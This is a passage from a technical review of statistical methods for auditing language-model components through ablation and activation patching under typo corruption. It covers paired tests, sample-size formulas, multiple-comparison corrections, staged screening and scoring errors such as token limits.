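| Jamshidi and colleagues | First round only | More pressure each round | 2 of 3 |

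Conversations are the hardest benchmarks to use because each new prompt includes the model's previous answer, so an intact and an ablated model receive different inputs from the second round onwards. To keep the inputs equal, an experimenter could record one conversation with the intact model and give the same transcript to every ablated version. This would measure the component's effect on the model's next answer, but not on the course of the conversation.

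The suite by Kodavali and Singh comes closest to what an audit of typos needs, because it has paired questions, three severities and small open models. However, it lacks the reliable check of answers that Otmakhova and colleagues provide. An audit could sensibly combine the two approaches by corrupting new questions at several severities and having people answer the altered versions without seeing the originals. The FLUKE items could serve as a final check on other kinds of change, although 100 items per test is too few to detect small interaction contrasts.

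Neither suite controls the number of tokens, so the clean and altered questions will often be misaligned for activation patching. Image benchmarks avoid this problem because added noise leaves the number of image patches unchanged. An experimenter could keep only the pairs with equal numbers of tokens, but this would select milder typos and keep different pairs for each tokenizer.

Public test items may also be contaminated, meaning that a model saw the questions and answers during training. Otmakhova and colleagues suspected this when models ignored a negation added to a maths problem and answered the original version, although misreading the problem would cause the same mistake.

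Contamination can also distort a contrast. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20 of 100 clean questions, and typos stop it from recognising those questions. Removing the component that retrieves memorised answers would lower the clean score by up to 20 points and leave the corrupted score unchanged. The contrast could reach −20, even though the component has nothing to do with handling typos. Experimenters can reduce this risk by publishing their corruption program and applying it to newly written questions, some of which they keep private until the final test.

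None of the benchmarks described here requires component-level results. RobustBench comes closest to supporting them, since it lists each model's architecture and offers more than 80 robust image models for download, which an experimenter could ablate directly.

Outsiders can test a closed language model only by changing its input. They can send GPT-5 a misspelt question, but they cannot switch off one of its attention heads, because OpenAI does not release the weights. A developer can run such tests internally, as McGrath and colleagues did at Google DeepMind. Almost all other evidence from ablating components comes from open models, and it may not apply to closed ones. Even among open models, Tsuji and colleagues found signs of protective neurons in only one family, Qwen, in their typo experiment.

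## How much data a component comparison needs

If removing a component lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, the ablated model will get about two fewer questions right on a 100-question test, which could easily be chance. The number of questions an experimenter needs depends on how often the intact and ablated models give different answers, how small an effect matters, and how many components are being tested.

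### Only disagreements count

The intact and ablated models answer the same questions, and on most of them they are both right or both wrong. Those questions carry no information about which model is better. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives the standard test for such paired results, McNemar's test, as

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of questions that only the intact model answers correctly, and $c$ is the number that only the ablated model answers correctly. A $\chi^2$ above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that $b$ is 47 and $c$ is 23 on a test of 1,170 questions. Accuracy then falls by 2 percentage points after the ablation, and $\chi^2$ is $(47-23-1)^2/70$, or 7.6.

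With very few disagreements, an exact calculation is better. If the ablation had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Five losses and no gains would then give a two-sided p-value of 0.063, and six losses and no gains would give 0.031. An experiment therefore needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 5% level.

### The sample-size formula

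Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of questions needed to compare two models on shared questions. Let $\delta$ be the difference in accuracy that the experimenter wants to detect and $d$ the share of questions on which the models disagree. The formula is then

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

The significance level $\alpha$ is usually 5%, which makes the first $z$ 1.96. The power $1-\beta$ is the chance of a significant result when the effect is real. For a power of 80%, the second $z$ is 0.84.

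For a 2-point loss with 6% of questions in disagreement, $N$ is $7.85 \times (0.06-0.0004)/0.0004$, or about 1,170 questions. If the two models answered different questions and scored 80% and 78%, each would need about 6,500. Pairing greatly reduces the number needed here because an ablated model usually gives the same answer as the original. Kotawala found a median reduction of only 2.15-fold for pairs of models on a public leaderboard. An ablation that changes more answers needs more data, so the experimenter should estimate $d$ in a small pilot.

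Some common calculators can easily lead to the wrong sample size. In Kotawala's example, the correct size is 1,028, but three of five formulas and tools gave 515 when combined with a standard adjustment for pairing.

If the clean and corrupted differences are independent, their variances add in the interaction contrast, which roughly doubles the required number of questions. The table assumes that the models disagree on 6% of questions in each condition and that the component matters only on corrupted inputs, where removing it lowers the score by 2 points.

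| Quantity tested | One component | 1,024 heads, Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on one kind of input | 1,170 | 3,580 |
| Interaction contrast | 2,350 | 7,190 |

(The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests.) The contrast needs fewer questions than this if an ablation tends to change the same answers in both conditions.

The audit of Qwen3-32B outlined earlier, with 500 questions and 128 sublayers, could detect only large effects. On the same assumptions, it would have 80% power to detect a contrast of 4.3 points in a single sublayer chosen in advance, or 6.7 points with a Bonferroni correction for all 128. Adding new questions helps more than adding corrupted versions of the same questions, because versions of a question tend to succeed or fail together. Kotawala found that such grouping affected comparisons on the exam MMLU-Pro. Four of the nine gaps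 between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the test to resolve reliably, and allowing for similarity between questions on the same subject raised that to six.

A graded score, such as the log-probability of the right answer, can reveal effects that accuracy misses. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small on copying a sequence of words, which it did correctly 99.5% of the time, and on addition, where it scored 0%. Accuracy could hardly rise on the first task or fall on the second, but log-probability could still change on both. However, log-probability can also change when none of the model's answers do.

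### Which published effects are large enough

*Fragile Reasoning* tested activation patching on 60 failures per model. The 95% intervals for the share of failures recovered are 59–82% in Llama, 2–14% in Mistral and 0–6% in Qwen. The difference between Llama and the other two models is far too large to be chance, but it is still unclear whether patching worked properly in Mistral and Qwen.

The gaps between attention and MLP removals are much smaller. Qwen's gap of five failures cannot be significant in a paired test. Mistral's gap of six would be significant only if attention removals also fixed every failure that MLP removals fixed. The published totals do not show how many failures both kinds of removal fixed.

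In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Qwen answered 35 of 100 maths questions correctly, with a 95% interval of about 9 points either way. Removing either sequence mechanism lowered the score to zero. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because the model lost 35 correct answers and gained none. Falcon's score fell from 40% to 16% without Mamba-2 in the last third of its blocks, but this result is less certain because the 16% comes from only 50 questions. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.003, which is convincing for a planned test but above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017 for all 30 results of this kind. Removing attention from the same blocks left a score of 26%. The two ablations differ by five questions out of 50, which is too few to show that the late Mamba-2 paths matter more for maths than the late attention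 paths.

Tsuji and colleagues had much more data, about 4,900 definitions for most models. A contrast from that many definitions has a standard error of roughly one point, so the choice of definitions probably doesn't explain the contrasts of +4 and +5 in three Qwen models, even allowing for rounding. The weak point is the number of random controls. Even if an ablation does more damage than all $B$ random ones, its p-value can be no smaller than $1/(B+1)$. This minimum is 0.5 with one random set, as in the typo experiment, and 0.17 with five, as in the hybrid study. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random sets.

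The best adapter gain that Labiosa and colleagues measured, +1.1 points in Llama-3-8B, is too small to rely on. Its standard deviation over three training runs was 0.1, but all three runs used the same 500 questions, so this figure doesn't include variation from the choice of questions. If 6% of answers changed, the choice of questions alone would add a standard error of 0.4 to 1.1 points, depending on how closely a question's six corrupted versions agree.

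### The largest effect in a thousand

Suppose an experimenter measures the contrast for 1,024 heads on 500 questions, and none of the heads has a protective role. Each estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 1,024 estimates will be about 3.25 standard errors above zero, so the top head will appear to have a contrast of about +5 points, even though its expected contrast on new questions is zero.

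Luck also inflates the measured size of real effects that top a ranking, so the audit ends with a retest on fresh questions. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) picked the head whose replacement most lowered a model's preference for the right name, and acknowledged the possible inflation by labelling the head's large effect "selection-conditioned".

Huang ran such a retest after ranking the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying examples. On 100 new examples, ablating each of the five heads separately lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the 1,000 random sets of either kind had an average effect as large as that of the chosen heads. Huang calculated these averages from effects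 already measured one head at a time, so the comparison needed no extra runs of the model but does not show what happens when five heads are ablated together.

Huang then tested whether the five heads matter specifically for copying by subtracting their effect on addition from their effect on copying. This difference between two losses has the same form as the interaction contrast. It was 0.139 (p = 0.078) at first and 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a larger, preplanned run with 500 examples. The main effect held up easily, but the difference between effects, which is harder to measure, shrank by more than half.

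Rankings can be less stable than Huang's, which had a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small varied widely from one input to the next. When they resampled the data 100 times and searched again for the connections responsible for a behaviour, they got substantially different sets. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) proposes a search method whose results overlap at least as much between samples, and usually more. An experimenter can check stability with little computation by resampling the questions and counting how often each component stays near the top.

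The control can also include the selection of components. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patched random values into each head, ranked the heads by how much these values happened to help, and then patched the top ones together. This gives the control the same chance to benefit from luck as the real result.

Too few random controls can produce false findings even with a large test set. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested image models that combine Mamba layers with attention on 50,000 images. As a control for each mean ablation, they shuffled the numbers in the change that the ablation causes, which produces a disturbance of the same size at the same place. With one shuffle per block, ablating each of three blocks in the largest model seemed to do 0.12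 to 0.14 points more damage than the control. With ten shuffles, the differences fell to between 0.00 and 0.09, and none remained significant.

They also ran this comparison on corrupted images. In their smallest model, one of 12 blocks differed significantly from its control on the 50,000 clean images. On 10,000 corrupted images, four blocks did under JPEG compression, four under noise, five under blur and none under reduced contrast. Testing only on clean images would have missed most of these differences. Under noise, removing early Mamba blocks lowered the score by up to 4.1 points more than the control did. Under JPEG compression and blur, the control usually did more damage than the real ablation.

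### Bonferroni and false-discovery control

At an uncorrected 5% level, testing 1,024 heads that do nothing would produce about 51 false positives. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Holm's version, which Kousar and Zia used, gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$ for $m$ tests, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

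The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false-discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that the experimenter reports. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The first $k$ results then count as discoveries, with a false-discovery rate of at most $q$. If 20 of 1,024 heads pass at $q = 5\%$, the threshold is 0.00098, which is 20 times as lenient as Bonferroni's. Detecting a 2-point loss at that threshold takes about 2,550 questions instead of 3,580. However, about one of the 20 heads may be a false positive, which is acceptable for a list of candidates but not for the claim that one particular head protects a model against typos.

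*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) applied this correction to 18 ablation and patching tests in six models, and 14 remained significant. The correction has to cover every test the experimenter ran. With 128 sublayers and 24 corrupted conditions, that would be 3,072 tests, unless the experimenter decides beforehand to average over conditions.

An experimenter who wants to show that a component has no effect needs an equivalence test, because none of these corrections can show that. The test checks whether the whole 90% interval lies within a margin too small to matter. Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 points and found an interval of −0.044 to +0.016 for the average difference between real and control damage in their smallest model. Ruling out an interaction contrast of 2 points in either direction would take about 2,570 questions, if the true contrast is zero and the models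 disagree on 6% of questions in each condition.

### Screening in stages

It takes less data to rule out most heads than to confirm one. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) ranked 448 heads on 80 items, then tested the effect of removing the top-ranked ones on held-out material. The ranking carried over, but the effect sizes differed.

For 1,024 heads and a true contrast of 2 points, a two-stage design could work as follows.

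1. Measure every head on 2,600 questions, clean and corrupted, and keep the 50 with the largest contrasts.
2. Test those 50 on 5,100 new questions, with a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests.

A head with a 2-point contrast has about a 90% chance of passing the first stage and an 80% chance of then passing the second, so its chance of passing both is about 72%. The design needs about 5.8 million answers, compared with 14.7 million for testing every head on 7,190 questions. The first stage cannot be much smaller, because with 500 questions the same head would have a 36% chance of reaching the top 50. A head with a 5-point contrast would still have about a 94% chance.

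### Errors that more data cannot fix

Labiosa and colleagues tried to make Phi-3.5 robust to typos by training an adapter on layers 15 to 19, with an extra penalty for changing the model's internal representations. The adapter lowered accuracy on corrupted maths problems by 3.5 points when answers could run to 512 tokens. The researchers had first measured a 7.3-point gain and believed the adapter worked, but they had limited answers to 100 tokens. That limit cut off many solutions before the final line, and the program scored them as empty. Raising the limit also changed the result for a Qwen2.5-7B adapter from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 7.5.

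The token limit had rewarded short answers. Suppose an intact model would solve 80% of problems without a limit but finishes only half of its solutions within 100 tokens, while an adapted model would solve 75% and finishes 65%. If solutions of any length are equally likely to be right, the models score 40% and about 49% under the limit, so a real loss of 5 points looks like a gain of 9. A larger test set would only have made the false gain look more certain.

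The researchers recommend a control matched for answer length, to show how much of a gain comes from shorter answers alone. One way is to make the unmodified model answer as briefly as the modified one, for example through its instructions, and score both with the same length limit. They add that scoring existing models again with a higher limit takes almost no extra work.

The same error could produce a false interaction contrast. Removing a head might make a model write longer solutions only when the question contains typos. If a token limit cut those solutions off, they would be marked wrong, and the head would appear to protect against typos. Reporting the share of unfinished answers in all four conditions would reveal this.

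Huang found a different error in existing ablation code. To remove one head, the code zeroed part of the attention sublayer's output, but the model has already mixed the outputs of all the heads by that point, so the code deleted a slice of the mixture. The effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with those from a correct ablation, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Huang's corrected code checks before each experiment that the ablation changes only the chosen head's values.
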